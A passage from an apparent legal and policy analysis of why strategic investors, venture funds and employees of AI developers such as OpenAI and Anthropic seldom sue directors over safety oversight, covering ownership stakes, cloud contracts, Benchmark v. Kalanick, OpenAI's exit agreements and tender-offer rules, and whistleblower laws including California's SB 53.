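OpenAI's other strategic investors also combined their investments with commercial deals. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, alongside a partnership with Amazon and computing capacity from Nvidia. Amazon's $50 billion would buy about 5.9% of OpenAI at the round's final valuation. AIStockWire counts $248 billion in Amazon contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, of which about $138 billion appears to be OpenAI's.

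SoftBank paid its $30 billion in three instalments, the last on 1 October 2026 with money from a bond sale. It has now invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI and owns about 13% of the company, as the Chinese business news site 每经网 reported in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). SoftBank is also a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme.

*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic at about 1.65 billion shares each before the listing. Amazon also held notes convertible into another 1.84 billion shares. An ownership cap, which Amazon chose not to waive, limited conversion at the listing to about 293 million of those shares. Converting the remaining notes would raise Amazon's stake from 14.6% to 23.6%, but the notes carry no right to sue until they convert.

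Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, valued Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about $161 billion and Google's at about $147 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. It also depends on both companies for sales, since about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee.

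Microsoft and Nvidia invested later and own smaller stakes. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to the research site AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By the time Anthropic listed, its minimum commitment to Microsoft had grown to $47.2 billion. In the private sale that accompanied the offering, Nvidia bought 0.91% of the company for $10 billion and Microsoft bought less than 0.1% for $1 billion.

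All these promises are large relative to Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had committed at least $475 billion to cloud computing by October, when its half-year revenue was $16.28 billion.

xAI had strategic investors as well. Nvidia and the network equipment maker Cisco joined its $20 billion funding round in January 2026, a month before the merger with SpaceX. Nvidia has therefore invested in all three developers, and sells chips to all three.

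### What the contracts give the partners

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers what they supplied up to September 2024. Staff had to anonymise many details, so readers often cannot tell which partnership a particular term comes from.

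The cloud companies received equity and, to varying degrees, a share of revenue. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, so much of the money came back as sales. One cloud company noted internally that it had little to lose on the equipment, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the developer ran out of money.

Several terms gave the investors influence or information. At least one contract let a cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. One developer could not release a model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. One cloud company saw weekly revenue figures. Multiple partnerships gave the investor access to the developer's core technology, and at least one placed employees of one company inside the other's teams.

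A partner with that much access might learn of a dangerous model long before a shareholder could through an inspection, but it would have trouble using what it learned. These contracts usually require confidentiality, and a partner that used its access to gather evidence for a lawsuit would probably lose that access. One cloud company in the FTC study valued its partnership for showing it what AI infrastructure the market would need for years ahead, which is worth far more to it than a derivative recovery.

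Formal board seats were scarcer. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit for some months, but gave up the seat in July 2024. It was still to receive information from OpenAI, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would also hold regular meetings with stakeholders, partly to strengthen collaboration on safety and security. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years before he left OpenAI's in 2023. Google could own at most 15% of Anthropic and had no vote, director or observer there.

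### What a suit would gain them

Suppose a supplier owns 10% of an AI developer and is certain to win a derivative suit that recovers $500 million. Its share of the recovery, before any legal costs, is $50 million. If the supplier also has a $50 billion cloud contract with the developer and makes a 20% profit on it, or $10 billion, a 0.5% chance of losing the contract cancels the gain from the suit.

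No plaintiff is certain to win. If the supplier has a one in ten chance of success and its law firm takes 20%, its expected gain falls to $4 million. A one in 2,500 chance of losing the contract is then enough to make suing a mistake. The condition s·p·(1 − f)·R > r fails by a wide margin.

Actual stakes give similar results on the same assumptions about the suit.

| Investor | Approximate stake | Expected gain from the suit | Purchases promised by the developer |
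|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft at OpenAI | 27% before dilution | $10.8 million | $250 billion |
| SoftBank at OpenAI | 13% | $5.2 million | Shared data centre projects |
| Amazon at OpenAI | 5.9% | $2.3 million | About $138 billion |
| Nvidia at OpenAI | 3.5% | $1.4 million | Chips, total not public |
| Amazon at Anthropic | 14.6% | $5.8 million | At least $110 billion |
| Google at Anthropic | 13.4% | $5.4 million | At least $121.3 billion |

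Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon are about $11 billion a year. At that rate, Amazon would take in as much revenue from Anthropic in five hours as it could expect from the suit. Microsoft would need less than three hours at the rate OpenAI was paying it in the autumn of 2026.

This comparison overstates the danger to existing contracts. A suit by Amazon against Anthropic's directors would not entitle Anthropic to cancel its orders. AIStockWire found that Anthropic may end its minimum-spend deals with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, except for some undelivered capacity in Microsoft's case. The cancellation terms of most of OpenAI's contracts are not public. A supplier that sued would mainly risk its next contract with Anthropic and the everyday cooperation that makes the current one profitable. Anthropic keeps buying more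 capacity, and the suit is worth so little that even a slight drop in the supplier's share of future orders would cost it more.

A supplier that owns shares in the developer also has to consider their value. If a suit against Anthropic's directors lowered the share price by 1%, Amazon would lose $1.6 billion on paper, around 275 times its expected gain from the suit.

A stake of that size gives Amazon a reason to want good oversight that the condition for suing leaves out. Suppose better monitoring lowered by just one in a thousand the chance of a disaster that would halve Anthropic's value. That would be worth about $80 million to Amazon, much more than any likely recovery. So a large investor may care a good deal about whether directors heed safety warnings, but a public lawsuit, usually years after the event, would be an odd way to make them do so. An Amazon shareholder who thinks Amazon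 should have pressed harder would have to take that up with Amazon's own directors.

### Competition law and passive stakes

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models that compete with those of the AI companies they have invested in. Anthropic's prospectus, as Lichtenberg quotes it, describes conflicts of interest with these partners as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened its inquiry, said in November 2026 that these investments create the deep conflicts that had worried regulators.

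American competition law makes it safer for such an investor to remain passive. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits share purchases that may substantially lessen competition, but it exempts anyone who buys solely for investment and doesn't use the shares to reduce competition. The rules that require advance notice of large purchases mainly concern voting shares. Section 8 generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. An investor that holds non-voting stock and appoints nobody to the board avoids much, but not all, of this law.

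In November 2024 the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its Anthropic stake, as part of its case over Google's search monopoly. Anthropic opposed the request, and the department dropped it in March 2025. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, and that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, thinks the big technology companies stop short of controlling stakes only because control would attract scrutiny.

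Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock suits an investor in this position. It has the same economic rights as the public's Class A shares and converts to Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer, so the investor can stay passive without lowering its eventual sale price.

A derivative suit would put Google in charge of a case against a rival's directors and give it grounds to seek evidence about how the rival tests its models, though it would not give Google control of Anthropic. Few competition lawyers would recommend such a suit, because Google's defence is that it does not interfere with Anthropic. Anthropic could also object to Google as a plaintiff. A derivative plaintiff must represent the company's interests fairly, and Delaware judges consider whether the plaintiff's own economic interests conflict with them. A competitor might well fail that test, or get only heavily restricted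 access to documents.

Google and the fund manager Fidelity bought just under 10% of SpaceX for $1 billion in 2015. Later share issues have diluted their stakes, but Google may still be among the few outside holders above the 3% minimum that SpaceX's bylaws set for suing. That minimum shuts out ordinary pension funds, but it may allow Google, which sells a competing chatbot, to sue over Grok.

### Venture funds and other financial investors

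Financial investors have no cloud contracts to protect. A venture capital fund raises money from pension funds, universities and other institutions, buys stakes in young companies, and aims to return the proceeds within about ten years. It loses money on many of its investments, and a few very large successes produce most of its profit.

A venture fund's main asset, apart from money, is its standing with founders. The founders of the most promising companies can choose among investors, and they talk to one another. If a fund sued one company's board, other founders might refuse its money. On the illustrative figures, a fund with 2% of Anthropic would expect to gain $800,000 from a suit, but missing one good investment would cost it many times that.

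In *Startup Governance* (2019), Elizabeth Pollman writes that people with different interests have overlapping roles on the boards of these companies. A venture capitalist on the board owes duties to the company as a director, but also works for a shareholder that wants a profit on its own timetable. Founders and employees also hold stock, but on other terms. Pollman connects these tensions with monitoring failures. Even investors who disagree about money may agree to leave a company alone while its value is rising.

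*Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023), by Brian Broughman and Matthew Wansley, argues that venture funds often want more risk than founders do, whereas older theory held that funds watch founders closely to limit risk. A fund owns stakes in dozens of companies and can profit from one enormous success even if most of the others fail, while a founder's wealth and career depend on a single company. To persuade founders to take more risk, funds offer them private benefits: a chance to sell some stock early, job security if growth stalls, and a soft landing if the company fails. Founders will accept this bargain only if they trust the fund to keep its side, so funds have a reason to build a reputation for leaving founders in charge.

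From the public's point of view, this theory fits AI oversight badly. When a developer releases a model despite a warning, a fund gets its share of the extra growth if nothing goes wrong. If there is a catastrophe, the fund can lose only what it invested, and other people bear the rest of the losses.

There is good evidence that venture capitalists monitor the companies they invest in. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend, 2016) studied cases where new airline routes shortened the trip between a venture firm and a company it had already invested in. Those companies then produced more patents, and more of them ended in a successful sale or listing. Since the new routes changed only how easily investors could visit, the investors' involvement probably caused the improvement. But the study measured innovation and profitable exits, and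 an investor can help with both while taking no interest in whether safety reports reach the board.

Wansley's *Taming Unicorns* (2022) adds that misconduct is easier to hide at a private company because its shares are hard to trade. At a listed company, short sellers and analysts can make money by exposing a problem, and journalists have more readers for the story. Funds that own private stock have nearly the opposite incentive, because exposure would lower the price they hope to sell at.

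Many of the funds have also invested in rival developers, which makes them even less likely to sue. GIC (2026), the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund that co-led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026, lists MGX and Fidelity among the other significant investors. MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi, has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Fidelity has invested in xAI. A precedent that made one developer's directors liable would apply to other developers incorporated in Delaware. Investing in rivals could arguably also give a fund a reason to support a suit, because a disaster at one company could lower the value of all three, and an investor in all three would gain the most from stricter boards. But that investor would still need another shareholder to take on the burden of suing first.

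Some venture funds would be suing their own people. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, sat on Anthropic's board while the company was private. An oversight claim over those years would allege that the directors, including her, received a warning and ignored it. Antonio Gracias, whose firm Valor Equity Partners invested in xAI, has long been a SpaceX director. This problem doesn't arise at OpenAI, because the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors.

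Funds also have to sell their shares, and under the continuous ownership rule they lose any derivative claim once they have sold them all. Many funds give listed shares to their own investors instead of selling them, but those investors did not own stock while the company was private, so they probably could not sue over what the board did then.

Managers of ordinary mutual funds might make better plaintiffs. T. Rowe Price, Baillie Gifford and Capital Group all joined Anthropic's May round, and such firms often keep a company's shares for years after it lists. A fund that did so could satisfy both ownership rules in a suit over a failure in the summer of 2026. Most of its business doesn't depend on pleasing founders, and its many other holdings would suffer if AI seriously damaged the economy. But these managers want to be invited into the next private round, and mutual funds have seldom led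 shareholder litigation even at listed companies. Sergey Chernenko, Josh Lerner and Yao Zeng found in *Mutual Funds as Venture Capitalists?* (2021) that mutual funds investing in large private companies are less involved in governance than venture funds and rarely have board seats, but negotiate harder for the right to get their money back.

### Benchmark v. Kalanick

The best-known case of a venture fund suing a founder is Benchmark's 2017 suit against Travis Kalanick of Uber. Benchmark had led an $11 million investment in Uber in 2011. By 2017 it owned about 13% of the stock, worth nearly $9 billion at Uber's latest valuation, and had about a fifth of the votes. One of its partners, Bill Gurley, had been on the board for most of that time.

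Uber's troubles became public over several months in early 2017. Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published an account of sexual harassment that managers had failed to stop. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber for stealing trade secrets through its purchase of Otto, a start-up founded by a former Google engineer. Reporters revealed that Uber had used software called Greyball to avoid officials trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. They also found that an Uber executive had obtained the medical records of a woman whom an Uber driver had raped in India.

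In June, Benchmark and four other investors wrote to Kalanick demanding that he resign as chief executive. He did so on 20 June, within hours of receiving the letter, and lost the board seat reserved for the chief executive. But he still had the right to fill three other seats, which shareholders had created a year earlier at his request. He appointed himself to one of them, and the other two were empty. With control of all three, he might have been able to influence the choice of his successor, or even to return as chief executive.

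Benchmark sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery on 10 August. It alleged that Kalanick had hidden what he knew about the misconduct, including problems with the Otto purchase, and that it would never have agreed to the new seats if he had told the truth. It also alleged that he had broken a promise, made when he resigned, to let the rest of the board approve whoever filled the two empty seats. It asked the court to cancel all three seats and remove him from the board. Kalanick denied the claims and called the suit a personal attack.

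The reaction to Benchmark's lawsuit shows what r can include. Within a day, another group of Uber shareholders asked Benchmark to give up its board seat and sell most of its shares. Benchmark felt it had to publish a letter to Uber's employees explaining why it had sued. Founders of other companies also now knew that Benchmark, a respected venture firm, would take a founder to court.

On 30 August the court sent the dispute to arbitration, as the shareholders' agreement required, and no judge ever decided whether Kalanick had committed fraud. In September Kalanick filled the two empty seats without consulting the board. Uber was then negotiating a large investment from SoftBank, which gave everyone a reason to settle. The board agreed to changes that would take effect with the deal, including equal votes for all shares and a larger board, which reduced the weight of Kalanick's three seats.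 Benchmark agreed to drop its case when the deal closed, and did so in January 2018. It sold part of its stake to the SoftBank group for around $900 million. Kalanick sold shares worth about $1.4 billion and stayed on the board for almost two more years.

Benchmark sued only Kalanick, and it sued directly, alleging that he had deceived it when it voted. It did not ask anyone to compensate Uber. Much of the evidence in the suit would have suited an oversight claim, but that would have required examining what the whole board, including Gurley, did about the harassment and the trade secrets. Another shareholder, Lenza McElrath, later brought a derivative suit over the Otto purchase. The Delaware courts dismissed it because he had not shown that a demand on the board would be futile.

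The financial incentives also differed. In a derivative suit, Benchmark could have expected 13% of whatever the directors or their insurers paid. A fight over control affects the value of the whole company. If keeping Kalanick from returning made Uber worth 1% more, Benchmark gained almost $90 million. Unlike the recovery in an oversight case, that benefit grows with the company's value, so it can justify a very expensive fight.

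Investors in today's AI developers could not easily bring a suit like Benchmark's. Benchmark had votes and a board seat, and its consent had mattered. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic that a founder would need to win by deceit, and the Foundation is the only investor with a say in who sits on OpenAI Group's board.

### Pressure without a lawsuit

Kalanick's resignation is also good evidence for the view that large investors don't need lawsuits. Five shareholders forced him out with a letter, months before any court could have ruled. Investors can also speak to directors privately, vote against them, or refuse to put in more money. If these methods keep boards attentive to danger, the absence of oversight suits may matter much less than it seems.

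The power of large investors varies by company. Private investors usually have contractual vetoes over matters such as a merger or a new class of shares, but rarely over product decisions such as the release of a model. These vetoes also tend to end when a company lists and its preferred stock becomes common stock, as happened at Anthropic in November. Anthropic also has no urgent need for another funding round. Mowshowitz put its money on hand at $131 billion even before the offering.

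OpenAI depends more on its investors. In the autumn of 2026 it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but when interest fell short it lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion of that (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Investors punish a board by staying away, but directors can't tell from a lower valuation which risk they are supposed to fix. It might even make them hurry to release something that sells.

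The written conditions on investors' money reveal more, because they record what investors chose to bargain for. Rijo found that up to $30 billion of Google's funding for Anthropic can depend on revenue targets, and that further money from Amazon depends on computing capacity. Broadcom, which is supplying chips on credit worth up to $42 billion, charges 9% interest, rising to 13% during a breach. At OpenAI, SoftBank reserved the right in 2025 to halve a planned investment of up to $40 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore risked losing half the investment if it delayed, while the attorneys general of two states were pressing it to keep its nonprofit in control.

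OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed that investors can put heavy pressure on a board without holding any votes. On 17 November the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to join him, and almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to go. Other investors pressed for his return, and some took legal advice on suing the directors. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

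A review by the law firm WilmerHale later concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, and the employees' threat may have influenced the outcome more than Microsoft's offer did. But the directors had said they could not rely on what their chief executive told them, and oversight depends on being able to do so. The investors used their influence to help restore him. Some of them considered suing the board for acting against management, whereas an oversight suit would accuse a board of failing to act.

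Microsoft and OpenAI had at least one arrangement meant for safety, a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve important models before release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Microsoft was the investor best placed to insist on the safeguard, but it also had a product to launch.

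Some pressure for safety may never become public. A partner that quietly persuades a developer to delay a model has no reason to announce it, and OpenAI said that its meetings with stakeholders would partly concern safety. Investors in a company worth more than a trillion dollars also have strong reason to fear an accident that would destroy it. But they judge that risk by its effect on their own investment, which can remain largely intact after an accident whose victims are mostly outsiders. If investors decide to accept such a risk, other shareholders can't find out from them what the board knew.

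## Employees and former employees who hold stock

Many employees of private AI developers own stock, and in theory they are the best-placed plaintiffs to sue the board. They often learn of a danger before any investor does. A safety researcher may have run the test that revealed it, written the warning and seen a manager decide whether to pass it to the board. Some employees took the job because they worry about AI, so they might sue even if they expected to lose money by doing so.

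Few current or former employees could sue in practice. Some do not own stock yet, and others have already sold it. Those who hold stock need the company's help to sell it. Some have signed releases of legal claims or nondisparagement clauses, which are promises not to criticise the company. Current employees who sue could also lose their jobs. Until May 2024, OpenAI combined several of these pressures in its exit paperwork.

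### OpenAI's exit agreements

The news site Vox described those papers on 17 May 2024. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed was a breach. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity (the stake they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars. Whistleblower Network News notes that Vox's anonymous sources gave the agreements as one reason few staff would talk publicly about the company.

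Sam Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then obtained company documents that cast doubt on these accounts. A termination letter with Kwon's signature gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their units. Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company for staff equity on 10 April 2023. Those documents let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and choose who could take part in tender offers.

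In two cases that Vox reviewed, the departing employee had seven days to sign, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. One man refused the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then changed its approach and warned him that he could not join any future tender offer unless he signed. He would have kept his units but might not have been able to sell them for years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who spoke to the *New York Times* about Microsoft's test in India, also refused to sign. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

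On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It removed nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an incomplete list of former staff, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Only five had publicly reported their release when the list appeared.

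OpenAI's statements that week addressed departing employees' promise of silence and the threat to cancel their equity, but not the release of legal claims they had also signed. The statements also did not rule out excluding people from tender offers.

### OpenAI's rules for selling shares

CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) describes internal documents that set out the rules for OpenAI's tender offers. OpenAI had held three by then, the first in 2021. Former employees usually had to wait months longer than current staff to sell, and in at least two offers they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. Former employees who had joined competitors had to sell separately, to OpenAI or to investors it approved. OpenAI said it separated them because the law required it to share certain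 information with everyone in the same offer. In earlier offers, that information had included unannounced negotiations with Microsoft.

Two other terms gave the company more direct power over a critic. Sellers had to comply with all company policies, and OpenAI decided whether they did. OpenAI could also buy out any former employee at fair market value whenever it chose. Some staff feared being forced to sell for nothing because they had reported their grants to the tax authorities as worth $0. OpenAI said it had never done this to anyone.

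The buyout term could have stopped a derivative suit even if OpenAI paid a generous price for the units. A plaintiff generally has to keep an ownership interest until the case ends, so OpenAI could have tried to end the case by buying the plaintiff's units. A judge might have refused to allow a purchase made for that purpose, just as Delaware courts make an exception to the ownership requirement for mergers designed to get rid of a claim. But few people would want to sue without knowing how a judge would rule on this.

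OpenAI changed its stock sale rules in June 2024. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), it gave current and former staff the same sales limit, let people who worked for competitors take part and promised not to enforce the buyout term. Current staff would still have priority if people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy. CNBC's account of the changes does not mention the condition about company policies.

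The later sales followed the more generous rules:

| Sale | Size | Who could sell | Limit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, to SoftBank | Not given here | Current and former staff who had held their units for two years | $10 million |
| October 2025, to several investors | $6.6 billion | Current and former staff with two years' service | $30 million |
| August 2026, to OpenAI itself | About $7 billion | Current and former staff | Not public |

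Fortune (2024) reported the terms of the SoftBank sale. Clark's *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (2025) reported the terms of the next sale, which closed at a valuation of $500 billion, according to Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025). The 2026 purchase valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

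OpenAI also controls when staff can donate shares to charity and receive the tax benefits. It opened a donation programme to current and former staff in November 2025, after an 18-month delay that had frustrated many of them, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

Former staff have much better access to sales than they did in early 2024. But OpenAI still decides whether to hold a sale, and the full terms of its recent offers are not public. An employee who sued the directors could not be sure of being allowed to sell in the next one. Someone barred from selling at the 2024 valuation of just over $80 billion might have gained by keeping the shares, because the company was worth about ten times as much by 2026, though new shares diluted the gain. Nobody could have known that in 2024, and a person with a mortgage or a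 tax bill may not be able to wait to sell.

This pressure should disappear if OpenAI lists in 2027. At Anthropic and SpaceX, staff can already sell their shares on the stock market, subject to any temporary restrictions they agreed to when the company listed.

### Terms at Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic also used nondisparagement clauses, but much less money depended on them. In mid-2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. A severance agreement offers extra pay, usually to someone the company has dismissed or laid off, and a person who refused to sign gave up that pay but kept any vested stock.

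The co-founder said that Anthropic had been removing the clauses since 1 June and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention the clauses. A former employee disputed this, saying that their agreement explicitly required them to keep the clause secret. Anthropic later released that person from the whole promise.

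SpaceX's reported terms were closer to OpenAI's. According to TechCrunch, SpaceX could ban current and former staff from tender offers for "an act of dishonesty against the company" or for breaking written policies. It could also buy back vested shares within six months of someone's departure, for any reason, and pay nothing if it had dismissed them for cause. One former employee said staff often did not know about the dishonesty rule when they signed up. HR Grapevine (2024) reported that SpaceX usually bought back shares about twice a year, so someone who was banned could miss several chances to sell.

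A company that decides for itself what counts as dishonesty could call an employee dishonest for copying safety reports for a lawyer. The six-month buyback right is a bigger legal problem for a potential plaintiff, who would lose standing along with the shares. SpaceX acquired xAI only in February 2026, four months before the listing, and it is not clear that the same terms applied to the stock xAI's staff received. Whatever the terms, SpaceX's 3% minimum shareholding now bars nearly all of them from bringing derivative suits.

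### Staff who own stock at the right time

Options and unvested stock units do not give staff standing, so new employees are often the least able to sue. Long-serving employees are more likely to own shares, but they are also the ones invited to sell in tender offers. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion.

About 600 people sold stock in OpenAI's October 2025 offer, for an average of $11 million each. Roughly 75 of them reached the $30 million limit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Those 75 probably still own some stock, since the limit stopped them from selling more. People below the limit could sell all their eligible stock, and anyone who did lost the right to sue over earlier failures. Some sellers gave their remaining shares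 to charitable funds, which would not have acquired that right because a gift is not a transfer by operation of law.

The buyout term refers to the interest of "any Assignee", and assignees are one of the two kinds of holder that Delaware's LLC statute allows to bring a derivative suit. Before OpenAI's restructuring, some staff may therefore have had standing to sue on behalf of the holding company, though not directly on behalf of the operating business beneath it.

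The ownership rules exclude many employees, but OpenAI and Anthropic both have staff who have owned stock for years and could meet every condition for an oversight claim.

### Whether a signed promise can stop a suit

A lifelong nondisparagement clause probably could not stop a stockholder from suing directors for knowingly ignoring a danger, even though it would seem to cover a complaint so plainly critical of them. The claim belongs to the company, so one stockholder's promise not to criticise the directors gives them no defence to it. If a court treated the clause as a covenant not to sue, it would conflict with the limits Laster set in the Fugue case, because a lifelong ban on all criticism is not specific to any transaction and could not protect directors from liability for intentional harm.

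The company might instead sue the employee for breaking the promise. Statements in court papers are generally privileged, so the directors could not sue over them for defamation, but the privilege does not always defeat a contract claim. In *Wentland v. Wass* (2005), a California appeal court allowed such a claim over statements in earlier court filings because the person who made them had agreed not to discuss the subject. A nondisparagement clause therefore works mainly by raising r, the cost of retaliation, which may deter an employee who has the right to sue.

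Confidentiality agreements raise a similar problem, since a useful complaint would describe internal warnings. Federal law protects people from trade secret claims if they reveal the secret in a complaint filed under seal, and Delaware courts accept confidential filings. But the federal protection does not expressly cover claims for breach of contract.

A general release is more dangerous to a potential plaintiff than a nondisparagement clause because it gives up legal claims over past events. Laster's limit on covenants concerns future wrongs, and people can ordinarily release even a fraud claim once the fraud is over, because otherwise nobody could settle one. If a release expressly included derivative claims, a former employee might be unable to sue over the years they know most about. A release that mentioned only the employee's own claims should not prevent such a suit. Either way, other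 stockholders could still sue, because an employee cannot sign away a claim that belongs to the company.

OpenAI's releases of legal claims may affect derivative suits more than its better-known ban on criticism does. They were not among the terms OpenAI said in 2024 that it was withdrawing. It is not publicly known whether they mention derivative claims.

The ban on criticism has lost much of its force. In June 2024 seven former OpenAI employees and four anonymous current ones signed an open letter about AI's risks and the need to protect whistleblowers (CNBC, 2024). In April 2025 twelve former employees accused OpenAI of betraying its mission and asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company as friends of the court, who offer arguments but are not parties to the case. The law professor Lawrence Lessig filed their request (Fortune, 2025). That same month, nine former employees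 joined a letter asking two state attorneys general to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring (Goldman, 2025).

The former employees probably brought no derivative suit because OpenAI had no ordinary stockholders until October 2025. Fear of speaking does not explain it, since many of them were willing to criticise the company under their own names.

### Whistleblower protections

Several laws protect staff who report wrongdoing, including some that override what they have signed. They differ in which reports they cover.

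| Law | Who can receive the report | What it can be about |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | Possible violations of securities law |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Government agencies, superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate | Suspected violations of law |
| California Government Code section 12964.5 | Anyone | Unlawful acts in the workplace |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and certain colleagues with power to investigate | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of SB 53 |

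SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up their right to whistleblower awards. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements under the same rule. But a board can ignore a dangerous model without misleading any investor, and the SEC may then have nothing to investigate.

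**California's limits on silencing agreements** apply more directly to exit papers. Under section 12964.5, a nondisparagement clause in a separation agreement must state that the employee may still disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. The employer must also tell the employee about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days for this. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have included exactly five business days. The statute protects disclosures only about conduct that is unlawful or that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. A researcher who believed a model was dangerous but could not point to any law the company was breaking might not be protected.

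SB 53, a California law on frontier AI developers that took effect on 1 January 2026, fills part of this gap. It covers reports of danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken another law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers may not prevent such reports by contract or retaliate against the people who make them. However, the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on the older statutes.

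None of these laws gives anyone standing to bring a derivative suit. SB 53 does not list courts among the places where an employee may report, so it may not protect someone who takes the same information straight to the Delaware Court of Chancery. Reporting to the attorney general first would be the safest course. The later suit would still not be a protected act, but a company that dismissed the employee soon afterwards would have trouble proving that the report played no part in the dismissal.

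SB 53 could help other stockholders more than it helps the employee. It requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for internal reports and to share the reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report does not have to go to an officer or director it accuses. Directors who receive a warning this way will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about it. A stockholder could request the minutes of meetings where the directors discussed these reports or should have discussed them.

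The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff of listed companies and their consolidated subsidiaries who report suspected securities fraud, even if they tell only a supervisor. Anthropic's and xAI's staff now have this protection, which could apply if they warn that their company is misleading investors about its safety practices.

### The cost to an employee with $5 million of stock

At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, an employee with $5 million of stock owns about 0.0006% of the company. Using the earlier illustrative figures of a one in ten chance of recovering $500 million, the employee's expected gain (s·p·R) is $293, so they would have no financial reason to pay $5 million for the suit. If a law firm pays for it and takes 20% of any recovery, the expected gain falls to about $235, and the employee should sue only if r is less than that.

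| Possible loss | Amount | Chance of it that cancels the $235 gain |
|---|---|---|
| All the stock | $5 million | 1 in 21,000 |
| A year's salary | $500,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| A year's delay in selling, at 5% interest | $250,000 | 1 in 1,100 |

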